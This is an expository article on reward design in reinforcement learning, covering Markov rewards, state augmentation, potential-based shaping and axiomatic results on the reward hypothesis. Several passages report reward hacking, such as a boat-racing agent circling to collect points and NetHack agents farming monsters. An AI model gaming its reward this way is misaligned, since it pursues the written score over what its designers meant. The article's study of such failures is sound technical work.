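# Reward design for ambiguous tasks and the limits of Markov rewards

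## Rewards, histories and ambiguous tasks

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring a high total numerical reward. The designer specifies the task by writing a reward function, the rule that assigns the rewards. The task might be winning at Go, moving a robot arm or answering questions politely. In most reinforcement learning work, the reward function scores one step at a time and ignores what came earlier. This convention is convenient and often harmless, but it rules out some ordinary tasks and doesn't help a designer whose own description of the task has more than one reading.

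### The standard model

Researchers usually model the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP has a set of states (the ways the world can be at a given moment), a set of actions, a table of transition probabilities, a reward function and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action. For a robot in a building, the state might be the square of floor it stands on, and the actions might be steps in four directions.

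As the agent acts it leaves behind a history, or trajectory, of states and actions: s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on. Step t of the history brings a reward rₜ. The return of the history is the discounted sum

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as the same reward received now. Discounting also keeps the sum finite when the history never ends.

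A policy is a rule that chooses actions. It is stationary, or memoryless, if it looks only at the current state, and deterministic if it never randomises. Since chance may enter through the transitions or through the policy, one compares policies by their expected return. The value function of a policy π gives that expectation for each starting state s:

Vπ(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | s₀ = s, actions chosen by π]

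An optimal policy is one whose value is at least as high as that of every other policy, in every state.

A Markov reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state, while a non-Markov reward depends on the history. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) gives the examples of a reward for bringing coffee only if somebody asked for it earlier and has not yet had it, and a reward for serving food only if the server's hands are still clean from washing. An agent that treats the coffee reward as Markov may learn to make coffee always, or never, regardless of what people ask for. In *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards*, Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues (2011) imagine a care robot that is rewarded if a patient takes a pill exactly once every eight hours.

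Whether a reward is Markov depends on what the state records. If the state included a list of open coffee requests, for example, the coffee reward would depend only on the latest step.

### A corridor with three cells

For example, suppose an agent moves along a corridor of three cells. The left cell, C, has a coffee machine, the middle cell, S, is where the agent starts, and the right cell, O, is an office. The agent can step left or right, and a step left at C leaves it where it is. The episode ends when the agent enters O. The task is to visit C and then O, and the state contains only the agent's location.

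The agent should go left, then right, then right again. This requires going left the first time it is at S and right the second time, but a stationary deterministic policy always takes the same action there. If that action is left, the agent never reaches the office, and if it is right, the agent arrives without coffee.

To see whether a reward could still make the errand the best course, suppose that entering O gives a reward of 1, entering C gives a bonus c, and γ is 0.9. Going straight to O has a return of 1. The errand gives c immediately and 1 two steps later, for a return of c + 0.81. An agent that walks back and forth between S and C forever collects c on every other step, for a return of c / 0.19.

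| Bonus for entering C | Straight to O | C, then O | Between S and C for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.53 |
| 0.19 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 1.58 |

A bonus below 0.19 is too small to make the detour worthwhile, and a bonus above 0.19 makes it worth repeating forever. At exactly 0.19, all three courses have the same return, so the agent has no reason to prefer the errand. Changing other rewards, such as adding a penalty for the walk back from C, cannot help either. The return of the errand is always 0.81 times the return of going straight to O plus 0.19 times the return of shuttling forever. Because this is a weighted average of the two returns, it cannot exceed both.

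The corridor is an instance of a general theorem. In any finite MDP with γ below 1, some stationary deterministic policy is optimal among all policies, including those that use the whole history. RL Theory's lecture notes *The Fundamental Theorem* prove this using discounted visit counts. The count for a state-action pair is the sum over time of the probability that the agent is in that state and takes that action, weighted by γᵗ at time t. The value of a policy from a given start is the sum over all pairs of reward times count, so it depends only on the counts, not on which pairs follow which. For any policy, there is a memoryless policy with the same counts from that start, and therefore the same value. Szepesvári (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes*, proves the theorem more directly by showing that it is enough to pick, in each state, an action that maximises the immediate reward plus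 the discounted optimal value of what comes next.

In the corridor, every stationary deterministic policy fails the errand, yet for any reward over locations, at least one of these policies is optimal. So no such reward makes doing the errand strictly best, even if the agent can randomise. An agent that goes left at S with probability 0.9 and always returns from C will have coffee on nine arrivals out of ten, after an average of nine trips to the machine, but for any such reward, some deterministic policy earns at least as much.

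Adding one bit to the state fixes all of this. Let the state be the agent's location together with a "has coffee" bit, which switches on when the agent enters C. The reward is 1 for entering O with the bit on and 0 for everything else. S without coffee and S with coffee are now different states, so a stationary policy can go left in the first and right in the second. The errand has a return of 0.9², or 0.81, which is strictly the best. Any delay lowers the return to 0.73 or less, and going straight to the office or shuttling forever gives a return of 0.

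This technique of adding a record of the past to the state so that a history-dependent reward becomes Markov is called state augmentation. Thiébaux and colleagues use a single extra bit in the same way, to reward only the first achievement of a goal. They also specify that an enlarged MDP is equivalent to the original problem when it allows the same actions with the same probabilities and gives the same reward along every matching history. A stationary policy for the enlarged problem then translates into a history-dependent policy for the original one, with the same value.

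Larger test problems have the same difficulty as the toy corridor. One of the tasks on which Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) train agents in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* is a coffee errand on a 12 by 9 grid. The agent earns a reward of 1 for going to the coffee machine and then to the office, so its position on the grid isn't enough to determine whether it has earned the reward.

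### Three faults

When a reward function leads an agent to do something its designer didn't want, there are three possible problems. The chosen form of reward may be unable to express the task, the reward may be written incorrectly, or the specification may be ambiguous. People often confuse these problems, but the remedy for one does little for the others.

The errand with a location-only state is an inexpressible task. The designer knows exactly what she wants, but no choice of reward values can express it. She has to change the state or use a different kind of reward.

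A reward is wrongly written when the chosen form contains a correct reward but the designer wrote down a different one. The simple reward works in the corridor with the coffee mark, but if the designer adds 0.3 for each entry into C as encouragement, the agent will shuttle between S and C forever, because this gives a return of 1.58 and the errand gives only 1.11. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes a very similar case from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The researchers who trained the agent used the game's score as the reward and assumed that it would track progress in the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It never finished the course, but it scored on average 20 percent more than human players. A reward for finishing ahead of the other boats would at least have specified the right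 goal.

Dharna and colleagues define reward hacking as an agent finding an effective but unintended way to obtain reward. This definition covers the behaviour whatever its cause. For example, an agent might shuttle back and forth for coffee because its state doesn't record the coffee or because of a carelessly designed bonus, and the behaviour would look the same in both cases.

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) formally define a pair of rewards, one written and one true, as hackable if some change of policy raises expected return under the written reward and lowers it under the true one. Their example is a cleaning robot whose owner cares equally about three rooms but rewards it only for the attic. Cleaning the attic alone earns more of the written reward than cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, though the owner would prefer the two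 clean rooms. Here too, the owner could have written a better reward in the same form by including the other two rooms.

### Defining the task and helping the agent learn it

The 0.3 for coffee was a mistake because the designer meant it as help, but it became part of the agent's goal. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, points out that standard practice uses one reward function both to evaluate the agent and to guide its learning. These two purposes can call for different rewards. A chess program rewarded only for winning gets very sparse feedback, so its designer might also reward it for taking the opponent's queen, although taking queens is not the point of chess. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, make the same distinction between reward that defines a task and reward that serves as "bread crumbs" along the way.

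Mixing the two is very tempting when agents rarely reach the true goal. In the dungeon game NetHack, players win by retrieving an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and returning to the surface. Agents win so seldom that a reward for winning alone gives them nothing to learn from, so researchers commonly train them on the game's score instead. The score is meant to guide agents towards winning, but it can become the task itself. Dharna and colleagues report that in a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed in the early levels and killed monsters repeatedly.

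Expressibility concerns only the reward's role in defining a task. A reward can define a task perfectly and still be hopeless to learn from, like the reward for winning NetHack. So failure to learn a task is not, by itself, evidence that no Markov reward can express it.

### The table-setting robot

Ambiguity is a third, separate problem. *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)* (Shah, Li and Shah, 2020) considers a robot that learns to set a dinner table by watching a teacher, who always puts the dishes down before the cutlery. This order may be a social convention that the robot should follow, or it may be a coincidence, and the robot's observations fit both. The finished table should look the same either way. The difference matters only when, say, the forks are at hand and the plates are still in the kitchen. The robot should then wait for the plates if the order is a convention,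 but start placing the forks if it is a coincidence.

More demonstrations of the same kind help only to a limited extent. They soon make pure chance an unlikely explanation, since a teacher who chose the order by tossing a coin would put the dishes first ten times in a row only about once in a thousand tries. But a teacher with an idle habit would produce the same ten demonstrations as a teacher following a rule. Asking other people doesn't help if they disagree. Shah and colleagues also raise the case of two culinary experts with firm and opposite opinions, who would leave the robot as uncertain as before.

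A more expressive kind of reward would not resolve the ambiguity either. Suppose the robot's state lists the objects already on the table. A large enough penalty for putting down a dish when cutlery is already there will enforce the order, and that penalty is a Markov reward. Leaving it out gives the other reading. The designer can easily write either reward but doesn't know which one to use. If the candidate rules concern past events that the state does not record, the designer has both an expressibility problem and an ambiguity.

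Researchers have responded to these difficulties in four main ways. Some keep Markov rewards and put whatever matters about the past into the state, often guided by the reward hypothesis, the claim that maximising a sum of scalar rewards can capture every goal. Others define the reward over histories. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020), for instance, uses finite automata, called reward machines, that track progress and issue rewards accordingly. Work on inverse reward design keeps the reward Markov but treats the designer's reward function as evidence about the one she had in mind. Shah and colleagues give up both the Markov form and the single known goal. Their robot plans with a probability distribution over formulas of linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences, with operators such as "eventually" and "until".

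## The case for Markov rewards

Researchers settled on Markov reward functions mainly because they make good behaviour easy to compute. Abel and Ho (2026) observe in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that the history of rewards has much more to do with computation than with what rewards can express. Defenders of Markov rewards have since added the theoretical argument that every goal meeting a few rationality conditions can be expressed by a Markov reward.

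### One step at a time

The computational argument starts from Richard Bellman's principle of optimality, which dates from 1957. Whatever an agent does first, the rest of an optimal plan must itself be optimal from the state the agent has then reached. In an MDP with a Markov reward, this gives an equation for V\*(s), the highest expected return the agent can get from state s:

V\*(s) = max over actions a of { r(s, a) + γ E[V\*(s′)] }

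Here s′ is the next state. The right-hand side contains one reward and one discounted value, and neither depends on how the agent reached s. Dynamic programming is the family of methods that solve such equations by working backwards from the end or by repeated substitution.

With the "has coffee" bit in the state, three short calculations solve the corridor task from the previous section, even though the corridor allows infinitely many histories. From S with coffee, a step right earns 1, so the value there is 1. C is one step further back, so its value is 0.9. From S without coffee, going left is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and going right is worth 0, so the agent should go left.

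Agents that don't know the transition probabilities can use the same equation. Many keep a Q-value for each state and action, which estimates the return from taking that action and behaving optimally afterwards. After each step, the agent moves this estimate slightly towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. It can learn from a single step because the reward depends only on that step.

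Abel and colleagues give two further reasons for studying Markov rewards. One is that economists, biologists and psychologists already use reward to represent the immediate worth of a state of affairs, such as the cost of buying a solar panel or the fitness benefit of a trait. If the state is described well enough, a designer can assign a value to each state of affairs separately and then reason about what happens when several combine or recur.

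The other reason to use Markov rewards is that there are far fewer observation-action pairs than histories. Suppose an agent can make 10 different observations and take 4 actions. A Markov reward then assigns a number to each of the 40 observation-action pairs. But there are 40²⁰, or about 10³², possible histories of 20 steps, and a reward over histories could assign a different number to each. An agent would almost never see the same long history twice, so it could not learn these numbers from experience. For this reason, Abel and colleagues doubt that general history-based rewards are a reasonable target for learning.

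This argument is strong against arbitrary rewards over histories but weak against rewards that depend on only a few facts about the past. Adding the coffee bit raises the list from 40 numbers to 80, which a defender of Markov rewards can accept because the bit can go into the state.

### Help that leaves the task alone

The Markov form also gives designers a way to help an agent learn without changing its task. The 0.3 bonus for visiting the coffee machine failed at this because the agent could collect it repeatedly. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm found the same problem in 1998 when they trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, so it circled the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates the problem with a row of four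 positions and a goal at the end. Each step gives a reward of −1, and the designer adds 3 for every step towards the goal. A step forward and a step back then earn 2 − 1 = 1, so without discounting, the agent can accumulate unlimited reward by moving back and forth.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of bonus that avoids this. The designer chooses a potential Φ(s), a number for each state that reflects how promising the state is. She then adds to the reward for each step

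F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

An agent typically earns a bonus for moving to a more promising state and loses the same amount if it moves back. With potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 in Klassen's row, the agent still gets an extra 3 for each step forward, but it now loses 3 for each step back. A step forward and back therefore reduces the total reward by 2, as it did before the designer added any bonuses.

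The proof consists of adding up the bonuses. Over a history of T steps, their discounted sum is

Σ γᵗ [γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the history ends in a terminal state with potential 0, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The same is true if the history never ends and the potentials are bounded, since γᵀ shrinks to nothing. So every policy that starts in s₀ has its return shifted by the same constant, and the ranking of policies stays as it was. In terms of Q-values, shaping subtracts Φ(s) from the value of every action in state s, which can't affect which action is best. Klassen points out that the same subtraction holds for every policy's values, so shaping preserves near-optimal policies as well as optimal ones.

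We can replace the harmful coffee bonus with a potential Φ that is 0.3 in every state where the agent has coffee and 0 elsewhere, including the office at the end of the episode. The agent receives 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 when it first enters C, then loses 0.03 on every later step with coffee. Entering the office subtracts 0.3 from the original reward of 1, leaving 0.7.

| Course | Return without shaping | Shaping rewards, discounted | Return with shaping |
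|---|---|---|---|
| C, then O | 0.81 | 0.27 − 0.027 − 0.243 = 0 | 0.81 |
| Straight to O | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Between S and C for ever | 0 | 0.27 − 0.27 = 0 | 0 |

The agent gets an early signal that coffee is good, but no policy can raise its total reward by looping back to collect that signal again. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects a common overstatement of this guarantee, which applies only to the total. Single steps around a loop may still carry positive shaping rewards.

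Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other transformation except rescaling the whole reward can make a bad policy optimal in some MDP. A designer who knows nothing special about the environment therefore has no other safe choice.

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that terminal states must have a potential of 0 in episodes of finite length. If the designer gave the office a potential of 5 and every other state 0, going straight there without coffee would have a return of 4.5, more than the 4.46 for completing the errand. The guarantee still holds if the potential changes during training, so a designer can start with a rough guess and improve it.

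The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the agent will learn quickly. Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that for several learning algorithms, shaping is equivalent to starting the agent's Q-values at the potential. The potential works like prior knowledge, which may be good or bad. Klassen remarks that the ideal potential is V\*. In the corridor, this would give every correct step a shaped reward of 0 and every wrong step a negative one, so the agent wouldn't need to look ahead. A poor potential can mislead the agent for a while. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) works through a grid with lava in it, where the potential is the negative of the distance to the goal, scaled so that the start has −1. Halfway to the goal, the best step forward earns a shaping reward of at most 0.12, but stepping into the lava ends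 the episode and earns 0.5. Over a whole episode, the total shaping reward is the same whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, so only the task reward distinguishes the two outcomes.

Designers who don't use the formula lose its guarantee. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a study of rewards written by language models, acknowledges that its generated rewards lack the discount correction and carry no such guarantee. A bonus given once for reaching a milestone can't accumulate, but it may still change which history the agent prefers. A bonus given at every step may lead the agent to delay finishing.

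Ng and colleagues also applied shaping to a task with ordered steps. In one of the experiments that Klassen describes, an agent had to collect numbered flags on a grid in order. They expanded the state to record which flags the agent had already collected, and built the potential from that record. Proponents of Markov rewards usually handle such tasks by expanding the state in this way, and the practice was already routine in 1999.

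### The reward hypothesis

A separate question is whether Markov rewards can express every goal worth having. The usual answer is the reward hypothesis, which Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, proposed in 2004. According to the hypothesis, "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives over time.

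Sutton later co-wrote *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which offers the bolder hypothesis that intelligence and its associated abilities, including knowledge, learning and perception, serve to maximise reward. This hypothesis concerns which abilities an agent will develop in pursuit of reward. Only Sutton's earlier hypothesis, about what a designer can ask for, matters for whether a reward can express a task.

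The reward hypothesis is vague. It doesn't define "goal", and it leaves open whether the reward may depend on the past. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) replaced it with a theorem. They treat a goal as a set of preferences over lotteries, which are probability distributions over finite histories. The designer prefers one policy to another if, from some number of steps onwards, she always prefers the lottery that the first policy produces.

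A large part of these preferences' appeal is that they don't refer to the environment. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) counts it as an advantage that a designer can specify rewards separately from the mechanics of the world, which she may not know. Someone who wants coffee delivered in one building presumably wants it delivered in another.

### Four axioms and a missing one

Four of the conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of choice under risk.

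- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the designer prefers one of them or is indifferent. She can't decline to compare them.
- Transitivity: if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then she likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: if she likes A at least as much as B, she also likes a gamble between A and C at least as much as a gamble between B and C at the same odds, and the reverse holds too. Bowling and colleagues illustrate this with fruit. Somebody who prefers an apple to a banana should prefer a coin that yields an apple or chocolate to an equally weighted coin that yields a banana or chocolate.
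- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences meet these four conditions if and only if there is a utility function u over outcomes whose expected value ranks all lotteries in order of preference. Here the outcomes are histories, so u gives each history a number.

It might seem that this already proves the reward hypothesis. Let the reward for a new step t after a history h be the amount by which the step raises utility:

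r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

where h·t is the history h with t added at the end. The rewards along any history then add up to its utility, apart from a constant, so maximising their expected sum is the same as following the preferences. But this reward depends on h. In the corridor, let u be 1 for histories that reach the office after the coffee machine and 0 for all others. The step from S into O then earns 1 if C appears earlier in the history and 0 if it doesn't, so the same step has two different rewards. In general, computing such a reward takes a complete memory of the past, and Bowling and colleagues note that a bounded agent or observer may be unable to do it.

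A Markov reward requires a condition that relates the value of a history to the value of its parts. Pitis took an early step towards one in 2019. According to Bowling and colleagues, Pitis added three axioms to the classical four and argued that the discount factor should be allowed to vary with the state and action, because a single fixed one can't capture every preference we might consider rational.

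In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) proposed an axiom called memorylessness. Under this axiom, a designer comparing two lotteries that start from the state where some history ended should rank them the same way whether or not that history came first. They motivate it by analogy with prediction. In a Markov world the present state contains everything relevant to predicting the future, so it seems reasonable that it should also contain everything relevant to comparing futures. From this axiom and the four classical ones they derive a utility with two numbers per step, a reward and a positive multiplier on everything that follows, which is far more compact than one number per history. A stronger axiom, additivity, fixes the multiplier at 1, so the utility is the plain sum of rewards.

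The analogy is the weakest part of the argument, because a state can be sufficient for prediction and still omit something the designer cares about. The bare corridor is an example, since the agent's location is enough to predict where it will go next.

### The Markov reward theorem

Bowling and colleagues use a related condition, temporal γ-indifference, which covers discounted, average and episodic reward in one statement. Let t be a single step, meaning an observation and an action, and let t·A be the lottery A with t placed in front. For every step t there must be a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for all lotteries A and B, the designer is indifferent between these two gambles:

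- t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise B
- t·B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise A

If γ(t) is 1, the odds are even in both gambles. One of the two lotteries will come after a delay t and the other without it, and the designer doesn't mind which, even if she likes A far more than B. For smaller values of γ(t), it's easier to translate the condition into utilities:

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)]

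Putting t in front shrinks the gap between any two continuations by the same factor, so it can't reverse their order or create a gap where none existed.

The theorem is that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there are a Markov reward r and a discount γ, both depending only on the current step, such that u ranks lotteries by its expected value and

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

with the empty history worth 0. The main part of the proof takes only a few lines. Define r(t) as the utility of the one-step history t. In the equation for the gap, let A be the history h and let B be the empty history. The left side becomes u(t·h) − r(t) and the right side becomes γ(t)u(h), which is the result. In the other direction, any utility of this form satisfies the gap equation, because r(t) cancels when one subtracts.

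Applying the formula to three steps gives

u = r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃)

With a constant discount, this is the ordinary return. A discount of 1 everywhere gives the total-reward or average-reward setting, and a discount that drops to 0 marks the end of an episode. The designer's preferences determine γ(t), and determine r up to a change of scale, so she doesn't choose among these settings separately. Bowling and colleagues give an algorithm that recovers both γ and r from a ranking of outcomes. It computes the discount for a step by comparing the utility of taking the step twice with that of taking it once.

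*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) describes the reward hypothesis as "axiomatically settled" by this result. Bowling and colleagues more carefully claim only to have specified completely what the hypothesis requires, and they neither affirm nor refute it.

Anyone who doubts that a Markov reward can express a particular goal can now look for the axiom the goal breaks. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, a designer wants to maximise one expected reward while keeping the expected value of a second at zero or above. The histories LL and RL each earn 1 of the main reward and −1 of the second, while RR earns 0 and 1. An even gamble between RL and RR meets the constraint and LL doesn't, so the designer prefers the gamble. If each option is mixed half and half with RR, both mixtures meet the constraint. The mixture with LL earns an expected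 0.5 of the main reward and the other earns 0.25, so her preference flips, which breaks the independence axiom.

Bowling and colleagues think the goal is at fault here. They show that it also violates a weaker condition, sequential consistency, which says that the best way to continue a history must not depend on pasts that could have happened but didn't. This seems to me the right requirement for a single decision-maker in most cases.

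A Markov reward is harder to insist on for a fleet of taxis with a legal limit on average emissions, because the law makes the amount one journey may emit depend on what the others emit.

### The errand and the fifth axiom

The coffee errand satisfies the four classical axioms because it has a utility function over histories, but it fails temporal γ-indifference if a history records only locations. Suppose the agent may also wait in the middle cell, S. Let A be the one-step history "office", in which the agent steps from S into O, and let B be "wait", in which it stays at S. Both are worthless alone because the agent has no coffee. Let t be the step from C back to S. After t the agent has coffee, so t followed by "office" completes the errand, while t followed by "wait" does not.

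The axiom requires the gap between the two longer histories to be γ(t) times the gap between the shorter ones. The gap between the shorter ones is 0, so the gap between the longer ones must also be 0, whatever the value of γ(t). But the designer prefers the completed errand. By the theorem, no Markov reward over locations represents her preferences, which is consistent with the failed search for a suitable bonus in the previous section. Bowling and colleagues trace one of Abel and colleagues' counterexamples to a violation of the same axiom.

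Defenders of Markov rewards reply that the designer chose a bad state representation. Adding the coffee bit to the state leaves her preferences unchanged but makes "office with coffee" and "office without coffee" different steps. Entering the office with coffee is then worth 1 and waiting with coffee is worth 0, whether or not they follow t, except that t delays them. The delay shrinks the gap from 1 to 0.9, so the axiom holds with γ(t) = 0.9.

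Bowling and colleagues build this reply into their theory. In a second version of the theorem, the preferences range over the designer's observations, which may include more than the agent's. The designer's state might contain a small automaton that tracks progress, and the reward needs to be Markov only over that larger state. They treat attitudes to risk in the same way. Suppose chance first gives an agent a reward of 0 or 1, and the agent then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. If the designer penalises variance heavily enough, the agent should choose the opposite of what it received. This violates temporal γ-indifference, but recording the first reward in the state restores it.

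In the second version, a designer who can see the coffee can give the right reward at the right moment, but an agent that sees only its location still can't tell which way to go at S. The agent also needs the bit, or some memory of its own.

This reply may also make the defence trivial. If a designer can add anything to the state, she can add the entire history, and then every reward is Markov by definition. The defence is meaningful only if a small addition is usually enough.

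### Three conditions for the recursion

In *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making*, Rosas, Hyland and Polani (2026) ask what it takes for Bellman's recursion to work, whereas Bowling and colleagues ask which preferences have a Markov reward. They split a decision problem into three parts: the dynamics, which generate histories; the return, which scores each history; and the aggregation, which turns uncertain scores into one number. The recursion works if each part meets a condition of its own.

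The condition on dynamics is that the next state depends on the history only through a summary that the agent can update at each step without revisiting earlier steps. In an MDP, the current state is such a summary.

The return, which scores a history, must split into one term per step, combined by an operation such as addition. Each term may depend on the past, but again only through an updatable summary, which can differ from the one used for the dynamics.

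Aggregation must respect both of these breakdowns. Averaging over the next step and then over the rest must give the same answer as averaging over everything at once, and we must be able to move an already certain reward outside the average. Ordinary expected value meets both conditions.

When all three conditions hold, the value of a history depends only on the two summaries and satisfies a Bellman-type recursion. The standard Bellman equation is the special case with expected values, addition and a Markov reward. In the corridor, the agent's location is a sufficient summary for the dynamics, but computing the return requires the coffee bit. Combining the two gives the enlarged state that made the errand solvable.

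Rosas and colleagues also describe what a designer can do when a condition fails. If the transition probabilities change over time, the designer can add a clock to the state. If the agent can't observe the state, it can plan with a belief, a probability distribution over possible states that it updates by Bayes' rule. If the return depends on progress through a task, a reward machine can supply a summary of that progress.

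Failures of aggregation need different treatment. Suppose the designer cares only about the average of the worst tenth of outcomes. Computing this average in two stages generally gives a different answer from computing it all at once. She can turn it into an ordinary expected value by moving all the probability onto the worst tenth. But the return determines which outcomes those are, so she has to know the return before she can set the new probabilities.

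In the ordinary probabilistic setting, the condition on dynamics can always be met, because the full history counts as a summary of itself. Rosas and colleagues point out that using the full history compresses nothing, so the recursion runs over the tree of all histories. With 40 possible observation-action pairs at each step, that tree has about 10³² branches by the twentieth step.

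## The case that Markov rewards cannot express some tasks

A designer who can add anything to the state can make any reward Markov. Abel and colleagues proved that if the designer cannot change the states and actions, no Markov reward can express some tasks, even when the agent needs no memory to behave acceptably. Later work found whole classes of such tasks. How much these results matter depends on what counts as a task, which researchers disagree about.

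### Alice and Bob

Abel and colleagues imagine a designer, Alice, and a learning agent, Bob, who maximises his expected return. Alice first decides what she wants Bob to do, then tries to write a reward function that will get him to do it. Even when she knows what she wants, such a reward function may not exist.

What Alice wants can take three forms:

- A set of acceptable policies. Alice sorts the stationary deterministic policies into good and bad. A reward expresses her task if all the good policies have the same return from the start state and every bad policy has a lower one. In a looser version, the good policies may have different returns as long as each of them beats every bad one.
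- An ordering of policies. Alice ranks some policies above others and may declare ties. The returns from the start state must follow her ranking.
- An ordering of trajectories. Alice ranks histories of a fixed length, and their returns must follow the ranking. She might want Bob to reach the goal safely within thirty steps, or failing that, to reach a subgoal within twenty.

Defining a task by its goal can leave out some of what Alice wants. Abel and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid from a well-known textbook, which has one goal square and one square on fire. "Reach the goal quickly" doesn't specify whether walking into the fire is worse than standing still, though Alice surely has a view on that.

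Their main theorem is that, for each of the three forms, some environment has a task that no Markov reward can express. Abel and Ho later restated it for sets of policies, claiming that every finite environment has such a task. That is slightly too strong, because if there is only one state, Alice can make any set of actions optimal by giving a reward of 1 for those actions and 0 for the rest.

### Two states and two actions

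A two-state environment is enough for the proof. Suppose Bob alternates between states s₀ and s₁ whatever he does, and in each state he chooses action a₁ or a₂. Policy π₁₂ takes a₁ in s₀ and a₂ in s₁, and the other three policies are named the same way. Alice wants Bob to use each action in exactly one state, which is a logical "exclusive or", so she accepts π₁₂ and π₂₁ but not π₁₁ or π₂₂.

Bob's actions don't affect where he goes, so his return is the sum of two separate parts. Let xᵢ be the discounted total he earns in s₀ if he always takes aᵢ there, and let yⱼ be the total he earns in s₁ if he always takes aⱼ there. Then Vᵢⱼ = xᵢ + yⱼ, and

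V₁₁ + V₂₂ = x₁ + x₂ + y₁ + y₂ = V₁₂ + V₂₁

If both mixed policies beat both of the others, the right side would be larger than the left. So no Markov reward expresses Alice's task, even in the looser version. For example, if she gives a reward of 1 for a₁ in s₀ and 1 for a₂ in s₁, π₁₂ becomes the best policy but π₂₁ becomes the worst of the four. The same sum rules out the matching ordering of two-step histories.

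Choosing a different discount factor doesn't help, because the equation holds for all of them. Abel and colleagues add that changing the transition probabilities doesn't help either. One way to see this is that improving a policy one state at a time never lowers its return and eventually makes it optimal. Because π₁₂ and π₂₁ differ in both states, a route from one to the other must pass through π₁₁ or π₂₂, which is then at least as good as the policy where the route began.

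A more natural example is the task "always move in the same direction" on a grid. Four policies are acceptable, one for each direction. But if a Markov reward makes all four optimal, it also makes optimal a policy that goes north in some squares and east in others, because any policy that mixes the actions of two optimal policies is also optimal (Skalse and Abate, 2024, *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*). In a summary for general readers, Abel and colleagues use the example of a robot that should go all the way round a block, either clockwise or anticlockwise. Whether it should step clockwise depends on which way it has been going, which can't be determined from its position.

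Markov rewards cannot express these tasks because several policies are acceptable but their mixtures are not. Every acceptable policy here is stationary, whereas no stationary deterministic policy could carry out the coffee errand.

### Why not pick one policy?

Skalse and Abate point out that a Markov reward can make any stationary deterministic policy optimal. The reward is 0 for the action that the policy takes in each state and −1 for every other action. For example, if Alice wants Bob to walk north forever, she can give him 0 for walking north and −1 for anything else. If a task is defined as a single desired policy of this kind, Markov rewards can trivially express every task.

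The same construction shows which sets of policies a Markov reward can make exactly the optimal ones. Alice must be able to define the set by listing the allowed actions in each state and accepting every policy that uses only those actions. To include both π₁₂ and π₂₁, she has to allow both actions in both states, which also admits the other two policies. A Markov reward also can't make a random policy the only optimal one, so Alice can't use one to require that Bob play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability.

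Skalse and Abate nevertheless define a task as an ordering of all policies, including random ones, because an agent facing a hard problem, such as controlling a robot, will probably never find the optimal policy. The reward therefore also has to rank the flawed policies the agent might find. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) uses orderings for the same reason. For example, the reward of 0 and −1 makes the right policy optimal, but it penalizes Bob no more for stepping into a fire than for taking a harmless detour.

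But an exact ordering is a very strict standard. A reward fails it by misordering even two policies so terrible that no sensible learner would end up with either. Alice needs to know how much she would lose by using the best available Markov reward as an approximation, which Skalse and Abate leave as an open problem.

Bowling and colleagues object to defining goals by behaviour at all. If the goal is just a list of acceptable policies, an agent can achieve it by carrying out one of them, which requires little intelligence. They prefer to start from preferences over histories, and they use this approach to explain two kinds of counterexample in Abel and colleagues' paper.

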